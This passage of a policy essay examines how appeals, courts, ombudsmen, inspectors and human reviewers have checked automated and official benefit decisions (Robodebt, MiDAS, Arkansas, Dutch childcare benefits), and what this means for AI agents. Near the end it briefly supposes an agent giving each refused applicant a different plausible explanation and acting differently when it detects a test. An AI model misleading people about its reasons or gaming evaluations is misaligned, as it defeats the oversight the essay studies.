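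The court later apologised for taking the strict line for too long. "We should have offered these parents better legal protection," said Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired its administrative law division, in DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021). DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported that a second parliamentary inquiry found the court had kept approving the rule even after its disastrous consequences were known.

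Others missed chances to see that the problem was widespread. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of a group of parents in a case known as CAF 11. *Ongekend onrecht*, the Dutch House of Representatives' report of the first inquiry, describes how the case was regarded as isolated and its problems as already solved. Parents elsewhere in the country remained liable for their debts.

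The number of people harmed depends on who is counted. DutchNews (2021) reported in February that officials had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters. By November it was reporting that the tax office had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and ordered them to repay money. According to The Independent, the first inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the tax office had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and that an innocent administrative error could trigger a fraud investigation. The government resigned in January 2021.

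### Michigan accused people who did not know

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to check whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. The agency was under financial pressure. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

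MiDAS made much the same mistake as Robodebt, but with quarterly wages. Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Her employer reports $3,900 in wages for the quarter. MiDAS spreads that over all 13 weeks, at $300 a week, so she appears to have worked during the seven weeks for which she truthfully reported no pay.

The agency then went further than Australia's by treating this kind of discrepancy as possible fraud. Fraud requires intent, which an average cannot show. Claimants in a later lawsuit, Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, alleged that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and automatically found fraud if they did not answer within ten days. Some people faced demands for tens of thousands of dollars.

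An accused person could protest to the agency and then appeal to an administrative law judge, but normally had only 30 days. Someone who had found a new job and stopped checking her benefits account might first hear of the accusation when the state took her tax refund. Even people who read the notice in time might not know what to dispute. In April 2016, Michigan's auditor general found that the agency needed to explain better why it accused people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

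The agency stopped leaving fraud findings entirely to the computer in August 2015, after press reports and a federal lawsuit. In 2016 it reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found an error rate of 93%, which implies more than 18,600 false findings of fraud. The Associated Press (2017) confirms that this rate applies only to those cases.

In roughly 28,000 other cases, the computer had identified possible fraud and staff had been involved to some degree. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages.

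The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the lower figure does not show how much difference the staff made. Even with human involvement, the error rate was very high. An employee who checks a suspicious case against the same averaged wages has no independent evidence that the person is innocent.

Bridge Michigan reports that the system wrongly flagged 40,000 people. The agency reported roughly 25,500 reversals while it still had about half of the staff-involved cases to review. The people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

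### Arkansas claimants challenged the algorithm itself

Arkansas paid for attendants to help disabled people at home. Nurses assessed how many hours of help each person needed until 2016, when the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. The algorithm used the answers to a standard assessment to place each person in a group, which determined their hours. The people whose hours the state cut that year included Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, according to a 2016 order by federal judge D.P. Marshall.

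Claimants alleged an average reduction of 43%, which would cut 40 hours a week to about 23. Two people with similar answers could need very different amounts of help, but the grouping was crude and the nurse could no longer add hours. The software also had errors. The Verge reported in 2018 that it mishandled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few.

People could appeal to the Arkansas Department of Human Services for a hearing, which could correct an assessment that wrongly recorded someone as able to eat without help. A hearing was much less useful to a person whose answers were accurate but whose group received too few hours of care, because the department's official rule set the hours for each group.

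Ledgerwood and others therefore asked a court to strike down the rule. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that prevented the department from cutting their hours. It also held that they did not have to complete the department's own appeals before suing, so they could challenge the algorithm itself instead of disputing their assessments one at a time.

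In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the algorithm, and barred its use until the department had made the rule properly. The department quickly adopted an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. Griffen held it in contempt, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the supreme court overturned that finding five to two in April 2019, because the emergency rule had complied with his order. A court can require an agency to consult the public about an algorithm, but the agency may then be free to readopt it.

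*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, says that the state used the old algorithm through 2018. The simpler algorithm that replaced it classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. Half a century earlier, in Goldberg v. Kelly, the US Supreme Court had ruled that states could not stop welfare payments before recipients had a chance to appeal.

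### How one mistake reached so many people

| Scheme | What made the decision | Practice began | Practice stopped | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed-rule software that averaged income | 2015 pilots; full launch September 2016 | November 2019 | Two court cases, and the solicitor-general's advice after the first |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials applying an all-or-nothing rule; a scoring model helped choose whom to check | 2012 | October 2019 | The highest administrative court changed its reading of the law |
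| MiDAS | Fixed-rule software that averaged wages and found fraud | October 2013 | August 2015, for findings without staff | The agency, after press reports and a federal lawsuit |
| Arkansas home care | An algorithm that assigned people to groups with set hours | 2016 | End of 2018 | Lawsuits against the rule, after which the state replaced the algorithm |

People had a formal right to appeal in all four cases. In Australia they used it and often won, but the government did not apply those rulings to anyone else. In the Netherlands many parents appealed to courts that applied the same harsh rule as the tax office. Michigan's procedure depended on people noticing and understanding an accusation within a month. In Arkansas the ordinary appeal was too narrow, and the claimants made more progress through other routes.

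Appeals were also slow compared with the software. Within about five months of its full launch, Robodebt had raised averaged debts against nearly 100,000 people. Carney's ruling came almost six weeks later. Even if the department had stopped that day, it would have had to reopen a vast number of files. A rule requiring it to pause similar cases after losing one would have limited the damage but not prevented it.

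Adding up the complaints sooner would have helped, but whoever did it would also have needed the power to act on the total. The Australian department had its summary of tribunal cases by May 2017, but it had a reason to do nothing: admitting the mistake would have meant giving up the savings and refunding money. Outsiders had more reason to look for a pattern but much less information. Welfare groups wrote to ministers about averaging as early as December 2016, and ministers dismissed them. The people who finally forced a change were mostly litigants who refused to treat their case as a private dispute over one debt or one care plan.

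An AI agent might have avoided some of these mistakes. Given a payslip and a letter, it could have noticed that a man had worked for only half the year and asked his employer for the dates. But the mistakes in these four cases were unusually easy to state. Once lawyers knew that the department was dividing an annual total by 26, they could explain in a sentence why the result was unlawful. An agent that gives too little weight to telephone calls, or to letters in poor English, may have no such rule written down. It could refuse 424 people for the same reason and give each of them a different, plausible explanation. A tribunal that heard the appeals one by one might then not realise that they had anything in common.

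## Which checks on officials' discretion have worked?

Some Australians won their cases against Robodebt at the tribunal, but the department kept averaging other people's income. A useful test of any check on officials is therefore whether it changed what they decided or how they behaved, and not only what their rules said. The result can be different for the person who complains than for everyone else.

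Governments have tried to control officials' discretion for centuries. The checks below all applied to human officials, not AI agents, and the evidence on them is uneven. Historians can show what happened to a particular colonial governor, but not how he would have behaved if he hadn't expected a trial. There are statistics on modern courts, and one internal check has been tested in a randomised trial.

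### Trials and complaints

Castile began putting royal officials on trial at the end of their terms in the Middle Ages, and Spain later took the practice to its American colonies. The trial was called a *juicio de residencia* because the official had to stay in the place he had governed while a judge heard the case. The judge questioned witnesses in secret and examined the official's records. In a public part of the trial, residents, including the Indigenous people over whom a governor had the most power, could bring complaints. The judge could fine the official, order him to compensate people and bar him from office. Officials usually had to name guarantors before taking up a post, so there was some money to collect.

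The judge was the weak point in these trials. He was often the official's successor, who could expect a trial of his own and so might want such trials to be lenient. Some judges took bribes. The judge sent to try Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, died within weeks of arriving in 1526, and his replacement died the following year. A court led by a rival of Cortés then collected a great deal of testimony, but the case never reached a final judgment. Even a well-run trial came too late for people who had spent years under a bad governor. Officials did pay fines, but historians disagree about how much the prospect of a trial improved their conduct.

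Sweden's constitution of 1809 created a parliamentary ombudsman to hear complaints about officials while they were still in post. Parliament elects the ombudsman, and the government cannot give the ombudsman instructions. Anyone can complain for free, even about a decision that affects somebody else, and the ombudsman can also start an inquiry without a complaint. Public bodies and courts must hand over the documents the ombudsman asks for, including secret ones. The ombudsman can prosecute an official for breach of duty. Prosecutions were a large part of the early work but are now rare, and the usual sanction is published criticism.

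The ombudsman has no jurisdiction over ministers. It also cannot replace an agency's decision, so an agency can accept the ombudsman's criticism and still leave the decision in place.

Many countries copied Sweden's ombudsman, usually without the power to prosecute. A 1989 talk published by the ACT Law Society describes Australia's version, which can only investigate and recommend. The office received 22,000 complaints in 1988 and dealt with almost half of the written ones within two months, at fairly low cost. But 9,500 of the complaints were outside its authority. These figures show that people used the office, but they don't measure whether officials behaved better because of it. The office also depends heavily on officials' honesty, and in Robodebt they misled it.

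### Courts and tribunals for disputes with the state

After the French Revolution, the law barred France's ordinary courts from interfering with the administration. Napoleon created the Conseil d'État (Council of State) in 1799 to advise the government on new laws and on people's complaints against officials. For most of the period before 1872, its rulings on complaints were formally only advice to the head of state. In 1872 it gained the lasting power to decide cases in its own name. It still advises the government, and some of its judges have worked in ministries. This closeness could make them too sympathetic to officials, but it also means they know how officials work and what files they keep.

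The Conseil's procedure helps people who suspect that an official is hiding the real reason for a decision. If a court makes the complainant prove everything, an official can win by saying nothing, but the Conseil can count that silence against the government. In the Barel case of 1954, the government had barred five candidates from the entrance examination for France's elite school for civil servants. The candidates claimed that the real reason was their supposed communist views. When the judges asked for the files, the government refused to produce them. The Conseil took this refusal as support for the candidates' claim and annulled the decisions.

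Unlike an order in one person's favour, an annulment can strike down a general rule for everyone. But for a long time the Conseil could do little when an administration ignored its rulings. It could not impose penalty payments on public bodies until 1980, and French administrative courts had no general power to order specific steps until 1995. A government that loses can also ask parliament to change the law, sometimes retrospectively.

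Britain relied more on tribunals. By the 1950s it had many, hearing disputes over matters such as pensions and rents, but they followed different procedures and some were close to the departments whose decisions they reviewed. In 1957 a committee under Sir Oliver Franks recommended that tribunals be open, fair and impartial, and that the government treat them as part of the justice system rather than the administration. A 1958 Act required many tribunals to give reasons on request, widened appeals to the courts on points of law, and set up a Council on Tribunals to oversee the system. Someone refused a benefit could typically appeal by letter, without a fee or a lawyer. The department sent its papers to the tribunal, which could replace the official's decision with its own.

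That changes results for people who appeal. The simplest way for the government to avoid a tribunal was to leave it out of a new scheme. Until 1988, claimants in Britain could appeal to a tribunal over a set of one-off welfare payments. That year, the Social Fund replaced those payments. Its officers had discretion over most of its grants and loans, within a fixed local budget, so it closely resembled the imaginary city's hardship fund. The Council on Tribunals had objected to the loss of independent appeals, but it could only advise. Parliament instead provided a separate body of inspectors, who could replace a decision after an internal review. This gave claimants more recourse than many discretionary schemes do, but the inspectors also had to consider the local budget.

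### Judges and inspectors in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gave people a general way to challenge federal agencies in court. A court can set aside an agency's decision or order the agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. But the Congressional Research Service explains that a plaintiff must challenge a specific action and cannot ask a court for the "wholesale improvement" of a programme. Someone who was refused benefits could challenge that refusal, but not the general quality of the agency's refusals.

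Agencies have several ways to avoid an adverse ruling. They can withdraw the challenged decision and argue that nothing remains in dispute, or they can ask the court to send the decision back for reconsideration, which ends the court's role. Revesz (2018), in *Voluntary Remands*, criticises courts for routinely granting these requests even though agencies can use them opportunistically. Agencies can also delay. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, describe how the Environmental Protection Agency handled a request to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos. An appeals court declined to intervene in 2013 because the agency had promised an answer by February 2014. The agency missed that date and several later ones before the court ordered a final decision by March 2017.

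Most decisions never reach a judge. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* examined all 90 of the EPA's rules on toxic air emissions and found that courts had reviewed only 8%. Courts can be even less involved in decisions about individuals. Shah's *Presidential Administrative Discretion* points out that the Act sets no consistent procedure for much of officials' everyday discretionary casework, and that presidents have used this freedom to influence the results. She cites policies in Donald Trump's first term that pushed immigration adjudicators to deny valid claims.

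Since 1978, inspectors general inside the larger federal agencies have provided a partial check on officials' discretion. An inspector general can start from a tip, a request by Congress or a routine audit. The law gives the office access to the agency's records and the power to demand documents from outsiders. It can trace a pattern across thousands of files, which a judge hearing one plaintiff's case usually cannot. But it reports to the agency's head and to Congress, and neither has to adopt its recommendations.

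The president can also dismiss inspectors general, but the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Congress may now find it hard to give inspectors stronger protection. According to Caputo, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter ended a 90-year-old settlement that let Congress shield the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president.

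### What happens after a court sends a case back

Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, studied how federal agencies' decisions fared in the appeals courts and what agencies did with the cases that judges sent back. If agencies simply reached the same result with better reasons, court review would change little besides the paperwork. Schuck and Elliott complained that administrative lawyers had long assumed, without checking, that review did more than this.

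In a discussion published as *Administrative Law Symposium* (Pierce, Elliott and colleagues, 1989), Elliott reported that agencies made a major change in about 35–40% of the cases that courts returned to them, a good deal more than he had expected. The researchers looked for other causes of the changes, such as political ones, and did not find any. Elliott attributed the changes to the agencies having to look again, rather than to how strictly the judges had scrutinized their decisions.

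*Deference Realities* (2026) used language models, trained on cases that experts had labelled, to analyse a large set of court decisions. It found no consistent link between how much deference the law required judges to give agencies and how often the agencies won. Win rates are hard to interpret, because people bring different cases when the rules change. Still, the finding gives some reason to think that how strictly courts review decisions matters less to the outcome than whether a case reaches a court at all.

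In Australia, Creyke and McMillan's *Judicial review outcomes* traced what happened after people won judicial review of federal decisions, mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s. About 60% eventually got a favourable decision when the agency reconsidered, but a large minority won in court and still did not get what they wanted. Rock and Weeks, in *Getting What You Want from Admin Law*, put this down partly to judicial review being mostly about procedure, so that it may have no remedy that meets the applicant's need.

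Winning in an appeals court has helped immigrants in the US, but such wins have a narrow reach. Walker and Saywell (2019), in *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, used a freedom of information request to obtain the decisions US immigration authorities made after appeals courts returned cases to them. The immigrant won on a returned issue in about half the cases, and the authorities denied relief in only about 20%. The rest were harder to classify. The process took 2.2 years on average, and 92% of the immigrants had lawyers.

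Walker and Saywell also found that the Board of Immigration Appeals discussed the court's reasoning in nearly 80% of its decisions on cases the courts sent back, and at length in nearly a quarter. They argue that courts could use this dialogue to correct errors across the system. That would be a large gain, because the appeals courts reviewed only about 5,000 cases a year, while immigration judges completed about 275,000 in 2019. But the board may not apply a ruling to people who never sued, even if it discusses the ruling in the case that produced it.

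Courts may have their largest effect on decisions that officials have not yet made. At the 1989 discussion, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that agencies prepare their everyday decisions with earlier rulings in mind. A former EPA employee in the audience agreed, recalling that after a 1972 ruling the agency's lawyers could send shoddy work back to the engineers and tell them to at least correct the maths. Another speaker, Peter Strauss, thought judges could also waste an agency's effort. One court had returned a complicated car safety rule partly because of a problem with the neck of a crash-test dummy. When someone asked whether the prospect of review changes decisions in advance, Elliott said this is "very hard to study".

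### Do councils improve when people sue them?

*Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change* (Platt, Sunkin and Calvo, 2009) compared the number of court challenges against 149 larger English councils with the star ratings that central government gave them from 2002 to 2005. The average council faced five challenges a year, but one faced 103 in 2002. The statistical model controlled for deprivation, population and type of council.

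Councils that faced more legal challenges had lower ratings, apparently because people sued bad councils more. Lawyers were probably not stirring up cases, since the number of publicly funded law firms nearby did not predict the number of challenges once the researchers had allowed for the local population. But among councils with the same number of challenges, those where the number had risen had better ratings. The researchers concluded, with some caution, that a jump in litigation can drive a council to improve.

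This second conclusion is weaker than it appears. If two councils each face ten challenges this year, but one faced ten last year and the other faced four, the model predicts a better rating for the council where challenges rose. That may only mean that councils with fewer past challenges get better ratings.

The model's estimates support this reading, if the researchers measured change from the previous year. Each challenge lowers a council's predicted score by 0.051 points on the model's internal scale, and each increase of one challenge over the previous year raises it by 0.032. A council that goes from four challenges to ten would therefore have a predicted score 0.114 points lower than if it had stayed at four.

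The researchers' 42 interviews, mostly with council officials, are better evidence of how courts influence conduct. Many officials took losing a judicial review seriously, even though a council that loses seldom has to pay compensation. They worried about the council's reputation, and they thought obeying the law was part of their job. Some were glad to have a judge tell them clearly what they owed people.

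A clear court ruling did not always change the help people received. In 2003 a court ruled that the London borough of Hillingdon had misunderstood its duties to young people who had arrived alone as child asylum seekers and had been in its care. The council had to keep helping them until they were 21, or longer if they were in full-time education. The ruling affected councils across the country, and many said central government did not give them enough money to comply. Some councils listed the young people under the correct section of the law but gave them much the same help as before. The real obstacle was a lack of money, and the ruling at least led councils to lobby for more.

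A later study, *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* by Bondy, Platt and Sunkin, looked more directly at what happened after court judgments in England and Wales. The Nuffield Foundation's *Report challenges Government criticism of judicial review* quotes the team as finding tangible benefits for claimants, and changes by public bodies even in cases that the claimants had lost. The Public Law Project, a charity that helps people bring such cases, was involved in the research and has an interest in this conclusion. But preparing to defend a decision could plausibly lead an official to notice its flaws.

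The American evidence on wider effects is less encouraging. Wagner found that public interest groups sometimes used the courts to expose clear violations in the EPA's air rules, but that the rulings did not seem to have much effect on the agency's other rules. Together, the studies support court review as a way to get a better result for someone who sues and wins, but give only weak support to the idea that it reforms an agency.

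### Inspectors who checked one another

Some of the strongest evidence about officials' conduct comes from a randomised trial of peer review, a check that involved no court or complaint. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) reports the trial, which Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, ran with the health department of King County, Washington. The department's food safety inspectors have wide discretion in practice, because they have to judge whether what they see in a kitchen counts as a violation and how serious it is.

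Ho randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review for about four months. Pairs of inspectors visited the same restaurant together, recorded violations separately and then compared them. They disagreed 60% of the time. The group met weekly to discuss the items that caused the most trouble, and the department used those discussions to write clearer guidance.

In more than 28,000 ordinary inspections that inspectors carried out alone, those in the peer-review group found 17–19% more violations than the others, and their results seemed to vary less from one inspector to the next. Ho assigned the groups at random, so peer review is the likely cause. The department later adopted it as standard practice.

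More violations do not necessarily mean more accurate inspections, though, because the inspectors may all have become stricter. The trial also gave restaurant owners no new way to contest a result. Peer review made officials' discretion more consistent, but the weekly meetings could also have spread a mistaken view of the code.

### The list that people could not question

Before 2015, the check on US watch-listing was mostly a formality. Officials put people on a list of suspected terrorists, and software compared the list with airline bookings. Someone who could not board a plane could complain to a redress programme at the Department of Homeland Security. The programme eventually replied by letter, without revealing whether she was on the list, why she might be, or whether anything had changed.

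Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, got an FBI agent's error corrected through a lawsuit, but it took years. Police detained her at San Francisco airport in January 2005, and after she left the country she was unable to return. The agent had filled in a form the wrong way round, ticking the lists he did not mean to put her on. She sued in 2006, but the government fought to keep its reasons secret, and the case did not reach trial until December 2013. The judge then ordered the government to correct the error throughout its records. A reviewer who had asked the agent about the form in 2005 might have resolved the matter within hours.

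In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general, who had access to watchlist records that travellers could not see, reported that the FBI had been late to remove names in 72% of the closed cases examined. The report exposed a general problem, but it did not help travellers find out whether it affected them.

In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled for thirteen people who had been unable to fly. The judge held that the procedure for challenging placement on the no-fly list violated due process because it gave them no notice, no reasons and no real chance to reply. A few months later the government told seven of them that they were not on the list. From 2015, US citizens and permanent residents who were denied boarding could find out whether they were on the list and sometimes get a summary of the reasons.

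The government could still try to end a lawsuit by removing the plaintiff from the list. It removed Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, and argued that this ended his case. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let him continue, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. If the case had ended, the government could have avoided court review of its methods by removing each person who sued, much as Robodebt's officials reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero.

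### Which checks need someone to punish?

An AI agent has no property to forfeit and no career to protect. If a city held a *residencia* for the agent that runs its hardship fund, the worst penalty would be to switch it off, and there is no reason to think the threat of that would make it more careful with the next file. The threat of a fine could still influence the director who chose the agent or the company that built it, although neither of them reads the letters.

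Published criticism also has much less effect on AI agents. The English officials responded to court rulings partly from concern for their reputation and partly from a sense of duty. A ruling affects an agent's decisions only if someone gives the agent new instructions, retrains it or changes the software around it. That change can immediately apply to every later application, whereas a large human staff may take years to abandon an old habit. A court ruling could therefore change an agent's conduct more completely than it changes that of most agencies, or not at all.

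The power to replace a decision doesn't depend on who made it. If a tribunal awards the woman $400 a month, she gets the money whether a caseworker or an agent refused her. Annulment works the same way, and so does the approach in the Barel case, under which a city that failed to produce its agent's records could lose for that reason alone. That would give the city a motive to keep them.

Returning a case for reconsideration is less dependable. Elliott thought agencies changed their position because people looked at the problem again. But an agent that reruns the same file may repeat its mistake. To get a real second look, the court would need to send the case to a human or require the city to correct the cause of the error first.

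Peer review has a similar problem. King County's inspectors learned from each other because they had noticed different things in the same kitchen. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, and any differences between their answers may be random. Pairing the agent with a human or a different model would be closer to what Ho tested, although models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes.

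Inspection could work better on agents than on people. An inspector can give an agent thousands of old files for which the right answers are known and count its errors, and the agent has no career reason to hide them. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that benefit agencies should be required to run such tests, because a few plaintiffs cannot police decisions made at the scale and speed of AI. They want agencies to compare the error rates of human and automated systems before choosing between them. To show that a stretched agency can manage this kind of evaluation, they cite the US tax authority's long practice of evaluating its telephone help lines.

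Such tests could work on an agent that does not fear punishment, but they would depend on the people who run them. The inspector needs protection from the deployer, because an agency that can dismiss its inspector, or choose which files the inspector sees, can make a bad agent look accurate. The test files also need to look like ordinary ones, since an agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

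## How many wrong decisions do appeals and human reviewers catch?

An appeal system corrects a wrong decision only if the person affected appeals and the reviewer notices the mistake. To judge such a system, we need to know what share of adverse decisions people appeal, the reversal rate (the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change in the appellant's favour), and how many unappealed decisions are wrong. Agencies and companies hardly ever publish the last figure.

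Some of the best figures come from American health insurance, American disability benefits and European social media. These figures mostly do not separate decisions made by staff from those made by software, and none is specifically about AI agents.

### A million refusals of medical care

In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover people who would otherwise have traditional Medicare. The insurers require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before certain treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials. The insurers reviewed their own decisions and fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the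 denials that were appealed.

At these rates, a million denials would lead to 115,000 appeals and 92,805 reversals. Nobody would look again at the other 885,000. If 20% of those were wrong, 177,000 mistakes would stand, and appeals would have corrected only about one mistake in three. But the 20% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of unappealed denials that are wrong | Mistakes left standing | Share of all mistakes that appeals correct |
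|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44,250 | 68% |
| 10.5% | 92,925 | 50% |
| 20% | 177,000 | 34% |
| 50% | 442,500 | 17% |
| 80.7% | 714,195 | 11.5% |

(The table counts every reversal as a corrected mistake and assumes that insurers were right whenever they upheld a denial.)

In the last row, the unappealed denials are wrong as often as the appealed ones. People make this assumption, often without noticing, when they treat a reversal rate as an error rate. In 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth over software that predicted how long people would need nursing care after leaving hospital. They claimed that the software was wrong 90% of the time, because patients won more than 90% of their appeals. But they also claimed that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, and nobody can learn much about the other 99.8% from such a small and unusual group. UnitedHealth denied that the software made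 coverage decisions.

Appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials. A doctor is more likely to appeal if the treatment is expensive, the evidence is strong and the clinic has someone to do the paperwork, so appealed denials would be wrong more often than the rest. But patients may also give up because they are too ill to argue, don't know that they can appeal, or pay for the treatment themselves. Their denials could be wrong as often as the appealed ones.

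There is some evidence that many winnable cases go unappealed. KFF found that the share of denials people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the reversal rate stayed above 80%. If people had already been appealing nearly all the strong cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have fallen. This evidence is weak, since the mix of denials may also have changed.

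A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer initially made a mistake. The doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. In that case, the denial was reasonable given the original file, although the patient still had to wait.

The health department's inspector general avoided these problems by choosing denials at random. For a 2022 report, its reviewers examined 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules. In every million denials, that would be 130,000 wrong ones, and appeals at the 2019 rates would have reversed a little over 60,000. Even if every reversal corrected a wrong denial, appeals would have caught only about half of them. The true share was probably lower because some reversals depended on new documents.

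On the same figures, about 7% to 14% of unappealed denials were wrong, so the 20% assumption looks too high for this programme, at least in 2019. It may be too low elsewhere. Ho and colleagues cite federal quality-control data showing that nearly half of food assistance denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice, although a defective notice does not always mean that the applicant should have received the money.

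KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports 2025 reversal rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans (which cover people on low incomes), and 43% in plans that people buy for themselves on the federal marketplace. The 67% is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because it covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. The new rules don't require insurers to report how many people appealed, so nobody can repeat the calculation above for 2025.

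Outside review may explain the gap between Medicare Advantage and the other plans. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The other plans have no such step. The inspector general has suggested that insurers look harder at a first appeal when they know an outsider will see their answer. The plans differ in other ways too, so this explanation is uncertain. But if it is right, the hardship fund could improve its internal reviews by sending every denial it upholds to a tribunal, without waiting for the applicant to write a second letter.

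### The same claim before two judges

The Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* shows that nearly a third of the disabled workers who applied between 2014 and 2023 and were awarded benefits succeeded only after appealing a refusal. Of every 100 applicants, 29 eventually received benefits. About 20 succeeded with their first application, 2 when the state office reconsidered, and 7 at a hearing before an administrative law judge.

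The hearings produced more than three times as many awards as the reconsiderations. That fits the idea that a body is slow to find its own mistakes but doesn't prove it, because judges also hear new evidence and an applicant's health may get worse during the wait. Some of the seven were therefore probably not entitled to benefits when they first applied.

The result also depends on which judge hears the appeal. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit office, analysed judges' decisions from 2007 to 2015. It estimated how often each judge would award benefits to a claimant who was average in every other respect measured, such as age and impairment. The rate was 46 percentage points higher for judges near the generous end than for judges near the strict end. The Social Security Administration assigns cases to judges at random (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand,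 2024), so strict judges do not systematically get weaker claims.

Agency officials told GAO that the variation was unsurprising, given how complex the cases are and how much discretion the judges have. They have a point, because many of the decisions require more judgement than checking a diagnosis against a list. By 2014, nearly half of the agency's disability decisions depended on whether someone could still do her old job or any other, up from 29% in 2000.

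But this makes reversal rates harder to interpret. If the city sends half of its agent's refusals to a generous tribunal member and half to a strict one, the agent will appear much less accurate in the first group, even though the same agent made both sets of decisions. A city could therefore make its agent look more accurate by choosing strict reviewers.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

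Few of the complaints that users in Europe make about online platforms' decisions reach anyone outside the company. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30%. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on a personal website, analyzes the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. It counts 14,989 disputes taken to independent dispute bodies, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms had decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that these bodies decided.

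Many of these losses may have had little to do with whether the platforms' decisions were right. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions that the centre, one of the largest of these bodies, made in the year to March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform had not supplied the post or other content in dispute, so the centre found for the user by default. In the 2,907 cases where it could look at the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the defaults as reversals raises that rate to 88%.

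The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where users usually have the most to lose. The centre had the authority to decide more than 5,000 of the disputes it received about suspensions. It was able to review the content in fewer than 150 of them, and disagreed with the platform in 35% of those it reviewed. Some platforms said they could not find the post that had led to the suspension.

A default ruling resembles the French judgment in the Barel case, except that the French court could annul the decision and these bodies can only recommend. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that after rulings by another body, User Rights, the final outcome matched its recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Someone whose account Meta has closed may therefore win her dispute and still be unable to log in. Some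 of these researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success.

Low reversal rates are just as hard to interpret. By Maynard's count, YouTube reversed 9.6% of internal complaints and the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%. YouTube may have made better initial decisions, or its reviewers may have been less willing to change them. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered clearly unfounded. These suspensions may reduce abuse of the complaint system, but they could also discourage people with good cases.

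### Do reviewers correct the software or follow it?

Human reviewers could catch mistakes before they hurt anyone, including the many that people never appeal. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee these algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them, and that the policies made faulty algorithms look safer than they were. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

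Much of the concern is about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence should raise doubts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but accuracy still fell from 82% to 45% among the most experienced.

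Language models can mislead trained people too. In a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73%, and the other scored 85%.

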